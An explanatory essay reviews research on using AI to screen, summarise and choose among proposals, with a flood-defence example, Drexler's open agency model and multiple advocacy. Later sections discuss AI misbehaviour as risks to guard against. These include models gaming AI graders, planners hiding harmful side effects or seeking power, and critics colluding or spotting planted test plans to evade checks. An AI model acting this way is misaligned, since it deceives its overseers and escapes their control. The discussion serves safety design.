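AI advice may also weaken the protection that a second reader provides. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry separately and meet if they disagree. If each wrongly rejects a good entry 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both reject it only 9% of the time. If both have read the same persuasive AI rationale, they are more likely to make the same mistake, and then they have no disagreement to discuss. The experiment recorded individual decisions, so it doesn't show how much of this protection would be lost.

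Lane and colleagues suggest letting an LLM filter out entries that fail objective criteria before people see them. This would save a lot of reading, and an AI can check whether a form is complete. But people working without AI advice passed 41% of the entries that GPT-4 had failed on objective grounds. Some of those people were probably wrong, and GPT-4 may have been wrong too. MIT Solve would need to know which judgments were wrong before it stopped reviewing those entries, so people should check a sample of the objective rejects as well.

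### When one AI chooses for many people

A filter can also make the surviving options more alike. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied this with AI agents that chose for people. It covered matters of taste, such as films, where an unpopular choice isn't an error, but a filter that favors familiar options would matter for proposals too.

The first study used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages that the person had followed. A generic agent was given no information about the person, while a personalised agent was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their posts. The researchers compared the agents' choices with a random pick from each pair. In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts, and agents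 using GPT-5-mini chose from the same catalogues. This time the personalised agent had a profile based on the person's conversations with ChatGPT.

Matz and colleagues measured three things:

- **Distinctiveness** is high when the chosen items are unpopular. In the Facebook data, 12,353 people followed the rapper Eminem's page and 69 followed the singer Edith Piaf's.
- **Topical diversity** is high when the choices are spread evenly over categories. It is the entropy of the choices, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, divided by its maximum, where *p* is the share of choices in a category. With four categories, eight films split evenly score 1, while six dramas and two comedies score 0.41.
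- **Psychological diversity** was, in the first study, how much the typical followers of the chosen pages differed in personality. In the second, it was how much the items themselves differed, according to a numerical representation of each.

The table gives the change from the human baseline in standard deviations.

| | Facebook, generic | Facebook, personalised | Catalogues, generic | Catalogues, personalised |
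|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agents moved people towards popular choices in both studies, and this shift was very large in the catalogues. Personalisation reduced the shift on Facebook and reversed it in the catalogues, but it also made each person's own choices narrower than with the generic agent. For example, an agent that has learned that someone likes crime dramas can choose obscure ones and still never offer a comedy.

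Personalised choices also did not always reflect a person's tastes. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. The main exception was an agent that had seen the person's earlier choices from the same catalogue, especially when it picked the whole list at once. But using that information made the choices less distinctive and less varied overall, as did choosing items one at a time. The study did not test whether people would have enjoyed what the agents picked.

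In the second study, ChatGPT also sorted the catalogue for some participants, who could still see all 150 items. This made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Having AI sort a list therefore seems much less likely to reduce variety than having it choose from the list, at least when people have the time and inclination to browse.

With proposals, the loss of variety could extend across organisations. Suppose four funders each have a 60% chance of rejecting an odd but good proposal. All four would reject it about 13% of the time if they judged independently, but 60% of the time if they all used the same model with the same instructions and followed its verdict. The rate for real funders would fall somewhere in between, and an unusual proposal would probably have a better chance if they didn't all use the same model.

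### When AI wrote the proposals too

GPT-4 screened human innovators' applications to a competition, but an AI curator will often have to judge the work of other AI systems, or its own.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks taken from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

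The last two weaknesses both matter for screening. A model that misses the key finding in a piece of research could also miss the one paragraph that makes a proposal excellent. And if it prefers its own output, a human proposal has to be better than the AI's to get the same score. Suppose judges would give a human plan 8 out of 10 and an AI's plan 7, but the AI screener adds 1.5 points to work like its own. The AI's plan would win by 8.5 to 8. If an engineer's flood plan is screened alongside 300 AI drafts, it may be the best plan and still not reach the council.

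The way a proposal is presented can also bias an AI judge. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists known biases of LLM judges, which can be swayed by an answer's position or length and tend to favour their own writing. In the paper's pilot, an AI judge marked an idea down because its citations showed that others had done related work. It gave a rival idea credit for novelty, although nobody had checked that idea's bolder claims. A screener with this bias would favour proposals that leave out their sources.

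AI-written ideas also seem harder for an AI to judge. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested LLM judges of novelty in six configurations. They scored between 80 and 87 on ideas written by people, but five of the six scored lower when AI-generated ideas were mixed in, and the worst fell from 80 to 57. Small changes to the prompt also mattered more with the mixed set. Removing one set of cautions lowered every score by 5 to 13 points on the mixed set, but never by more than about 3 on the ideas written by people.

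The model that writes the proposals may learn to produce what scores well with the AI screener. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, though this is one commentator's impression. The risk grows if an organisation generates thousands of drafts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, because this also selects drafts that exploit the screener's mistakes.

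AI screening of AI-generated proposals can still be useful. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a selection step improved a set of LLM-written hypotheses in all three preregistered tests with one model. The hypotheses were about machine-learning benchmarks, so researchers could check them against measured results. There is no comparable way to measure which of 300 flood plans a town will be glad it built.

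Screening proposals with a different model from the one that wrote them should reduce the screener's bias towards its own output, though the two models may still share many biases. An organisation could test for this before relying on the screener. It could collect pairs of human and AI proposals in which experts, without knowing who wrote which, preferred the human one, and count how often the screener picks the AI one. If it often does, the human proposals should go straight to a person.

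## When an AI summary changes the decision

Everyone in the MIT Solve experiment could open an AI-written summary of each entry, so the experiment could not show how the summaries affected people's decisions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLM summaries changed a text's framing or focused on its opening, and then tested whether a change in framing affected what people would buy.

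### How often summaries changed the framing

Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. If the two labels differed, the researchers counted the summary as having changed the framing.

To detect summaries that dwelt on the opening, the researchers split each original into three equal parts. Software turned the summary and each part into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then scored how similar the summary's list was to each part's. The researchers counted a summary as biased towards the opening if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third (0.90 and 0.84, for example), regardless of its score for the last third.

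| Model | Framing changed: reviews | Framing changed: interviews | Dwelt on opening: reviews | Dwelt on opening: interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

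On average, the six models changed the framing 26.42% of the time and dwelt on the opening 10.12% of the time. All six are far weaker than the best current models, so these rates may not apply today. But the two newest, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, changed the framing of interviews most often, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful.

Some of the changes may be labelling errors. When the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, it matched the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, its labels for a review and its summary would differ about 15% of the time even if every summary were perfect. That is roughly how often the labels differed for the two Llama models on reviews. The true figure for labelling errors is probably lower than 15%, because GPT-4o-mini would often make the same mistake on a review and its summary.

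It is also debatable whether every change is a fault. The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reviewer likes a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentions the return, which is probably what a shopper most needs to know. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* even describes the same summary as playing down the tablet's drawbacks.

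One peer reviewer objected that a shift in tone can be reasonable editing, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the review's verdict, and that people cannot write summaries at the scale at which companies use LLMs. They also argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The handling editor answered that, if this were true, summarising an interview would be pointless.

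### Would people buy the product?

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews or LLM summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers chose summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. People chose to buy about 84% of the time after reading a summary, compared with about 52% after reading an original review. Those who read summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

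The increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. The paper's abstract describes it as people being "32% more likely" to buy. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the unrounded figures, 83.7% and 52.3%, a gap of 31.4 points.

Accounts of the task differ. UC San Diego describes people deciding whether to buy a product, while ScienceBlog describes them choosing between two manufacturers, only one of which had a summary with a positive shift. The second task would be closer to choosing from a shortlist.

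If the two groups were similar in size, the published test statistic implies roughly 700 decisions, or about ten per person. The test treats decisions by the same person as unrelated, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A gap this wide would probably still be statistically significant in a test that corrected for this.

The experiment is good evidence that a wrongly positive summary can sell a product, but it did not include typical summaries, so it does not show their effect. Across the four models in the first version of the paper, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. If 4% of summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average rise would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that made good products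 sound ordinary could cancel out that rise.

The summaries were also shorter than the reviews and left out detail, which may have affected people regardless of the tone. A third group reading faithful summaries of the same reviews would separate the two effects.

However, a 4% error rate matters more when someone is choosing from a long list. Suppose an LLM summarises 300 flood plans and makes 12 poor ones sound excellent. If it correctly describes another 20 as excellent, 12 of the 32 plans that sound excellent are poor. A council that read only those 32 in full could catch the 12 mistakes but, as with any filter, would miss an excellent plan whose summary made it sound ordinary.

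### Eighteen attempts at a fix

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making the models more reliable. Three dealt with a separate problem, checking news about events after a model's training. The researchers tested the other 15 on summaries from three models. The table shows, for three of the methods, how often the models changed the framing of product reviews.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3-mini |
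|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.5% | 34.5% |
| Tell the model to stay neutral and cover everything | 24.0% | 15.2% | 25.5% |
| Summarise each third of the text separately | 20.7% | 15.1% | 22.6% |
| Make negative words less likely | 18.9% | 13.6% | 25.0% |

All 15 methods helped Phi-3-mini, which had the most room for improvement, but made Llama-3.2-3B worse. For Llama-3-8B, the best method lowered the rate by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Making negative words less likely is also risky when summarising a flood plan, because it could suppress words like "collapse".

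Every method, including those designed to prevent this, also made Llama-3-8B's review summaries focus on the opening more often. The rate rose from 7.0% to between 11.5% and 22.9%. A rise under every method suggests that something else changed too, perhaps the length of the summaries. A curator should therefore test a fix on the model and documents they will use, rather than assume that an instruction to be unbiased works.

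### Summaries on real websites

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) examined the AI summaries that TripAdvisor showed for 905 American hotels in November 2025. They used software to score sentiment from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94, while the customer reviews they summarized averaged 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

Part of this gap may come from comparing one summary with an average of many reviews. If 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and 15% score −0.60, the average is 0.72. A fair summary that mentions both praise and complaints could still score around 0.9, because the praise outweighs the complaints. The gap also has to be small for the best hotels, because their reviews score close to the maximum.

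The finding still matters to anyone comparing options because the summaries made hotels look more alike. If a poor hotel's reviews score 0.4 and a good one's score 0.8, adding 0.4 to the first and 0.2 to the second halves the difference between them. Adding the same amount to both would leave it unchanged.

There is also evidence that framing affects how more recent models rank options. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tested how 19 persuasion techniques in comparison articles shifted the product rankings of seven LLMs. All seven were susceptible, including GPT-5.4. The test measured how models respond to slanted sources, so it doesn't show how often they slant a fair one. But if a persuasive consultant writes one of the flood plans, an LLM may pass some of that persuasion on to the council.

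*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment on what happens when a summary leaves out weaknesses. The experiment randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers on an Asian car-sales website to seven groups. One group saw no summary. The others saw either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, with a label crediting AI, a label crediting a human editor, or no label. The table gives the share of shopper-and-car pairs that led to a dealer appointment or a purchase in five of the groups.

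| Summary | Appointment | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49% | 0.09% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 2.51% | 0.10% |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 0.12% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2.97% | 0.05% |
| Strengths only, AI label | 2.47% | 0.12% |

Without an AI label, leaving out the weaknesses led to more appointments, but the difference in purchases could be due to chance. With the label, shoppers who saw the weaknesses made more appointments but bought 38 cars, compared with 87 among those who saw only strengths. Choi and colleagues suggest that people believe AI has read many reviews, so they take the weaknesses it lists more seriously before spending about $62,000.

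The experiment did not measure whether buyers were happy with their cars, so the people who decided not to buy may have made good decisions. Still, the lost sales give sellers a reason to leave out weaknesses, and a department that wants its own plan approved has a similar reason.

### The gist or the exact details

A summary can also be accurate but vary in how much detail it keeps. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared two levels of detail in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants had to choose between options A and B. They clicked to reveal one fact at a time, wrote notes and decided when to stop. An LLM-based assistant could summarise their notes as gist, meaning the essential point, or verbatim, meaning the specific details. For two of the flood plans, the summaries might look like this:

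- **Gist:** A is cheaper and quicker, but B protects more homes.
- **Verbatim:** A costs £40m, protects 900 homes and takes three years. B costs £60m, protects 1,200 homes and takes five years.

The researchers also varied how predictable the search was. In the easiest version, each new fact tended to add less than the last, so people could tell when to stop. In another version, the value of new facts dipped and then rose again, which could lead people to stop too early. In the hardest version, the value followed no pattern.

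People with the assistant decided more accurately and felt more confident than people without it, especially when the search was less predictable. Gist summaries helped people combine the facts more efficiently, while verbatim summaries encouraged them to explore more. People given gist summaries also seemed less likely to search for too long, but this was reported only as a descriptive pattern.

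This suggests using the gist to help someone finish a decision and details to help someone who may be stopping too soon. However, the assistant worked from participants' own notes, so they had already seen every fact in the summary. A council that reads "A is cheaper and quicker" without having seen the plans can't tell whether the difference in cost is £1m or £20m. The assistant also asked participants what mattered to them or what they still needed to know, which may account for some of the benefit.

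### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A decision-maker can also get the same facts from a conversation or from a screen of charts and tables. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to either an LLM chatbot or a dashboard. Each person completed three manufacturing tasks, and each task required combining more pieces of information than the one before.

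The chatbot made the work feel less demanding overall and sped people up on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface led to consistently more accurate decisions. People did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions. Those who rated themselves as good with data did not reliably respond differently from the rest.

A likely reason is that a chatbot gives its answers one after another, while a dashboard keeps the figures in view. One answer is enough for someone who asks "Which plan is cheapest?", but someone weighing four plans on three criteria needs twelve figures, and would have to remember them or scroll back through the conversation. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two. The flood council could, for example, keep a table on the screen beside a chatbot that answers questions about it.

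### Two accurate summaries of one plan

Suppose the council has narrowed its choice to plans A and B. The engineers' report on plan A is forty pages long and mostly favourable. The plan relies on a steel gate that closes during floods, and on page 31 the engineers warn that the gate could jam open. An LLM could write this summary:

> Plan A protects 900 homes for £40m and takes three years to build. No other plan protects at least 800 homes for less. The engineers expect the gate to work throughout its fifty-year life.

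It could also write this one:

> Plan A costs £20m less than B and takes two years less to build, but protects 300 fewer homes. Its gate could jam open in a major flood. Water would then reach 400 homes within an hour, too fast for many people to leave. The engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 over fifty years, but it could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, because few such gates exist. B has no gate. Page 31 has more detail.

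Every statement in both summaries is true, but the first leaves out the jammed gate. Neither of Alessa and colleagues' measures would be likely to catch the omission. One would label both a mostly favourable report and a favourable summary "positive". The other compares only the first two thirds of a document, and page 31 is in the last third.

Averaging the risk into the total would hide it almost as well as leaving it out. A 1% chance of flooding 400 homes works out to four homes on average, so a summary could report that plan A protects 896 homes instead of 900. Readers couldn't tell from that figure that 400 homes might flood and people might drown.

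### What a summary should keep

A fact belongs in a summary if it could change which option the reader chooses. The curator can therefore leave out anything equally true of every option, such as that all the plans need planning permission, but should keep the main difference between each option and each of its rivals. Comparing every pair is practical only for a short list, because four plans make six pairs and 300 plans make 44,850.

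The worst plausible outcome should stay in the summary too. Some councils would accept a 1% chance of a jammed gate to save £20m and others would not, and the curator can't know in advance which kind will read the summary. But every plan has some imaginable disaster, so the council needs a rule for what counts as plausible. It could ask for every severe outcome with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance over the life of the plan, using the highest probability in the engineers' range. The same rule should apply to every plan. Otherwise, a curator who prefers B could mention that A's gate might jam but not that B's earth banks might collapse.

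Uncertainty matters most when it could change the order of the options. If option A protects 850 to 950 homes and option B protects 1,100 to 1,300, B protects more homes anywhere in those ranges. If B's range is 800 to 1,600, it might protect fewer homes than A, and a summary that gives only the middle figure of 1,200 would hide this.

Each important claim needs a link to the page it came from. A link to a forty-page report is much less useful, because few people will search it for one sentence. Even with exact links, readers may trust a fluent summary without checking it, much as MIT Solve's screeners agreed with the AI more often when they saw written rationales. Somebody should therefore have the job of opening the links, starting with those for claims about the worst outcomes.

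The second summary of plan A is about 85 words long. Four summaries of that length take under two minutes to read, but 300 would take nearly two hours. A curator who writes such summaries regularly can test them by giving some people the full reports and others only the summaries, then asking both groups to choose a plan. If most people with the reports choose B and most with the summaries choose A, the curator can ask the first group which facts decided their choice and check whether the summaries include them.

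## A proposal for advanced AI in which humans choose among competing plans

If the same AI writes the plans, picks the shortlist and summarises it, a council is unlikely to notice what it left out. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed splitting such work among several AI systems and leaving the choice to people. The essay is about AI that could help run projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but could also do great damage if it pursued the wrong goal.

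### How an open agency works

Drexler contrasts an "open agency", which resembles an organisation with separate departments, with a single agent that both plans and acts. For the flood plans, it would work roughly like this:

1. People write down the goal and the limits, such as the budget, and several AI systems draft varied plans. Most drafts go no further.
2. Other AI systems compare the plans, look for faults and explain what they find.
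3. People choose a plan. Drexler's follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, describes choice as a human function that AI supports.
4. Various AI systems carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own budget and deadline.
5. Independent systems check the results, and people use these checks to revise the plan.

One capable model could play all the AI roles if given different instructions for each. Adding a critic therefore takes some computer time, whereas an organisation of people would have to pay another salary. Drexler accepts that a single agent is fine for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving. But people already divide the planning, management and auditing of large projects among themselves.

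### Why separate planning from acting

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a single system that has a goal, plans in private and acts on its plan. It might resist attempts to change the goal, or seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Drexler expects an open agency to reduce these dangers. People set the goal in a request, so they can change it by making a different request. Other systems will carry out the plan, so the planner has to write it down, and people can reject a plan that is poorly explained. Budgets and deadlines leave less room for an open-ended pursuit of power. People can also correct the project as it goes, while with a dominant single agent they might get only one chance to set the right goal.

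*Role Architectures* adds that no single proposal, evaluation or action should carry very high stakes. The arrangement could then tolerate AI systems that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

A dishonest planner could still leave a harmful side effect out of a clearly written plan. Drexler recognises that LLMs can easily play deceptive or power-seeking characters, since they have learned from stories about them. The 2023 essays also rely on the fact that basic LLMs had no lasting memory or goals of their own. Many products now give LLMs memory and let them both plan and act, so designers would have to separate these roles deliberately. An open agency also does not by itself stop others from building a dangerous single agent. Drexler thinks preventing this may require human cooperation that is hard to achieve.

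### Accepting or rejecting a single plan

In late 2022 the researcher davidad outlined a related design that relies on mathematical proof, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. AI systems would help people build an understandable model of the world and express what they want in the model's terms. Other systems would search for a policy, and software would prove limits on how badly it could turn out according to the model. A "bargaining solver" would then pick a compromise between the people affected. Those people would read reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide together whether to go ahead.

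The proof covers only what is in the model, so if the model lists a hospital as a house, neither the proof nor the dominance test could protect it. But davidad expected that if one of the plan's main assumptions was false, people would find out before they deployed anything. In March 2024 davidad added a note that the draft was largely outdated. *Safeguarded AI*, davidad's programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, had taken its place. davidad still counts the newer programme as an open agency architecture in the general sense.

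People have a veto in davidad's design, but at the final stage they vote on one policy instead of choosing among several. This gives considerable power to whoever controls the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this power in votes on local spending. An official, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, they get a fallback amount set by law.

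Suppose the options lie on a line. The chooser's ideal is 5, the status quo is 2 and the proposer wants 10. The chooser cares only about distance from 5. The status quo is 3 away, so anything from 2 to 8 is at least as good, and the proposer offers 8. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes; a cautious proposer could offer 7.9 to make sure the chooser accepts.

The proposer does better when the status quo is worse for the chooser:

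| Status quo | Proposer's best offer | Distance from the chooser's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Oddly, this means voters can be better off if the official may spend some money without asking them. If the official may spend 4 without a vote, voters will approve at most 6. But if every pound needs approval, rejecting the proposal means spending nothing, so voters will approve as much as 10.

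Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where school boards could raise money up to a limit without a vote. The limit depended on what each district had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Where the limit was below what the middle voter wanted, the model predicts that a lower limit would lead to a larger approved budget.

The agenda setter may be honest. Romer and Rosenthal's typical example is a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that schools need the money. An AI that gives too much weight to one of its user's goals could have the same effect. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. A human official has to guess and may leave a margin for error, but an AI that has read years of a mayor's messages could make proposals much closer to the limit of what the mayor would accept.

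A longer list does not necessarily help. A proposer who wants 10 could offer 8, 9 and 10, and the chooser would compare all three carefully and pick 8.

### How a rival changes the offer

Now a second proposer, who wants 0, joins the first. If the first offers 8, the second can win with 3, which is 2 away from the chooser's ideal of 5. The first does better by offering 6 than by letting 3 win, and the second can answer with 4.5. The offers move towards 5, although neither proposer wants 5.

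This works because the chooser's ideal lies between the two proposers' ideals. If the rival's ideal were 7 instead of 0, it would offer 7 and win. The first proposer could beat that only with an offer closer to 5, which would be even further from its own ideal, so competition would stop at 7.

The rivals also have to compete rather than collude. Suppose the same two proposers face a second decision, equally important to the chooser, where the ideal is again 5 but the status quo is 8. If the first proposer cares three times as much about the first decision and the rival three times as much about the second, they can make a deal. The rival makes no offer on the first decision, which ends at 8, and the first proposer makes none on the second, which ends at 2. Both prefer this to getting 5 twice. The chooser ends up 3 away from the ideal both times, no better off than with the status quo.

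*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives more general conditions under which competition protects a user even if no AI shares the user's aims. The main condition is that some weighted combination of the AIs' preferences, plus a constant, comes close to the user's preferences. In the example on the line, suppose everyone's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from their ideal. At 8, the proposers' dissatisfaction is 4 and 64, an average of 34, and the chooser's is 9. At 5, the average is 25 and the chooser's is 0. The average is always 25 more than the chooser's figure, so ranking the options by this average gives the same order as the chooser's own ranking.

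Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI promotes good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company has an AI in the market, these biases can cancel out. If the maker of one drug has no AI there, none of the AIs particularly favours that drug.

In one version of their model, each company fixes how its AI will behave, and the user tests all the AIs and uses only the best one. If the combination matches the user's preferences to within ε, the user ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a mismatch of 0.02 leaves the user at most 0.04 worse off.

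The proof starts by supposing that the user is doing worse than that. Any company could then win the user by offering the perfectly aligned behaviour, which would make the user better off. Because the user's preferences are close to a weighted combination of the companies' preferences, at least one company would also gain from this. That company would switch, so the original situation was not stable.

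"Stable" here means a Nash equilibrium, in which no company can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others stay put. The theorem does not cover companies that change their behaviour together, as in the deal above. It also assumes that the user can work out how good the results from each AI would be. A hospital could test each AI on thousands of past cases, but a town that builds one flood defence has little to test them on.

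The researchers tested the main condition on 100 AI "personas", which they created by rewording a prompt. The best weighted combination of personas had about 52% less squared error than the best single persona on ethical judgements and about 75% less on film ratings. A plain average did worse than the best single persona on films, so the match depends on unequal weights, though the theorem doesn't require the user to know them. But reworded prompts are a weak substitute for rival companies, and a language model also produced the "human" judgements in the ethics test. In simulations of the competition itself, with five or six AIs and at most nine possible actions, the simulated user did at least as well as the theory predicted.

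### How presidents have used competing advisers

American presidents faced a similar problem with human staff. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed a system to keep advisers from narrowing a president's options. The national security adviser would act as a "custodian" who makes sure that the interesting options have advocates, makes up for differences in the advocates' resources, and catches faults in the process before they affect the decision. The custodian should not also advise on policy, defend it in public or carry it out.

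An option can disappear because nobody wants to raise it. The notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cite political scientist I. M. Destler's account of America's biological weapons, which only the Army really wanted. The issue did not reach the president because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. A formal White House study helped bring it to Richard Nixon, who renounced the weapons.

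*Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) contrasts two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954 Dwight Eisenhower had advisers with different views argue in front of him, and decided against sending ground troops. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson, whose approach discouraged debate, escalated the war. The comparison suggests that debate among advisers can help, but the presidents faced different situations. More advocates also would not have fixed a problem that George noted in the lively 1954 debate, where nobody had an adequate analysis to argue from.

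Multiple advocacy has several known weaknesses. Moens (1988), in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, tested it on four decisions from Jimmy Carter's presidency and found that it did not produce a range of options when the advisers largely agreed. The custodian could then help by joining the debate, but George's rules forbid this, and a custodian who joins too often is no longer neutral. Moens argues that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, turned from a broker into an advocate.

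Advisers can also rig a debate by including "straw man" options that nobody would choose, and crises leave little time for argument. Destler (1972) objected in *Comment* that George had said little about how the custodian would get enough power to do the job. Destler also quoted a former White House aide who observed that a president who chooses between pieces of advice is choosing between advisers, and so may be reluctant to overrule a proud cabinet member. Some presidents, such as Ronald Reagan, were more comfortable with consensus.

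George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, listed more occasions when the method appeared to have helped. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), concluded that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors but were hard to evaluate because they had been used unevenly.

Some of these problems should be easier to solve with AI. A council can give every proposer the same data, computing time and page limit, and it can reject a plan without hurting the proposer's pride. Agreement among advisers would still be a problem, because five copies of one model may propose five versions of the same flood wall. The council could require one proposer to avoid walls. It could also have each plan written by a system whose task is to make that plan succeed, which would make straw men less likely.

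### What happens when people consult several AIs

Drexler's essays contain no experiments, but researchers have tested parts of his proposal. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people used advice from one, three or five AIs to make predictions, such as whether someone earned over $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. Each person made an initial prediction, read each AI's advice and reasons in turn, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

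Panels of three AIs led to more accurate predictions than a single AI, but panels of five did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs all agreed, people tended to rely on them too much. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

If the AIs' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so the larger panels could have helped. But the AIs were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. People with five advisers also had more to read.

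*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a way to use AI without asking people to judge its advice. A person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than giving a person AI advice. The researchers say this is because people are not good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

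Suppose people are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The method would then be right about 83% of the time and would need the second person in 38% of cases.

Both studies used questions with known answers. They support using a few independent judges, but they don't show that people would choose better flood plans, let alone supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The full cycle of proposing, criticising, choosing, acting and revising remains a proposal.

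### Where the arrangement could fail

Dividing the roles may offer little protection if the systems cooperate against the chooser. A critic could understate the faults in a proposer's plan in return for the same treatment later. Copies of one model may not need such a deal, since models tend to favour their own output. A council could use models from different companies, prevent them from exchanging messages, and include plans with known faults to test whether the critics report them. These measures make collusion harder, though a clever critic might recognise the test plans and report faults only in those. They also cost more than giving one model several sets of instructions, so Drexler's cheapest version of an open agency is probably not the safest.

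A plan may also be too complicated for people to judge, even with critics to explain it. They might then choose the plan with the most persuasive explanation. *Role Architectures* similarly warns that people will keep using AI systems whose results appeal to them, whether or not those results are good for them. Drexler compares this to farmers breeding tobacco as well as corn.

Drexler's main answer to complexity is to carry out plans in steps and review each step. This works well if the early steps can reveal a mistake and people can still undo those steps. The town could build one section of an earth bank and see how it settles. But if the plan begins by demolishing the old flood wall, the first step is dangerous. A gate that might jam in a once-in-a-century flood could also pass every review for decades. In cases like these, critics have to find the fault in advance, and it may be wise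 to prefer a slightly worse plan that people can reverse.

Critics may all miss the same thing. In the flood case, they could all check the engineers' table without discovering that one of the "homes" was a hospital. Giving one of them a map or the ambulance service's records might help, but giving them different personalities wouldn't. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyses a similar choice between two human advisers, one who shares the leader's aims but may have much the same information as the leader, and one who is more biased but has independent or better information. Neither is always the better choice. For the council, a critic built by the company that makes flood gates could be worth hearing if it has data on how often gates jam, provided the council knows who built the critic.

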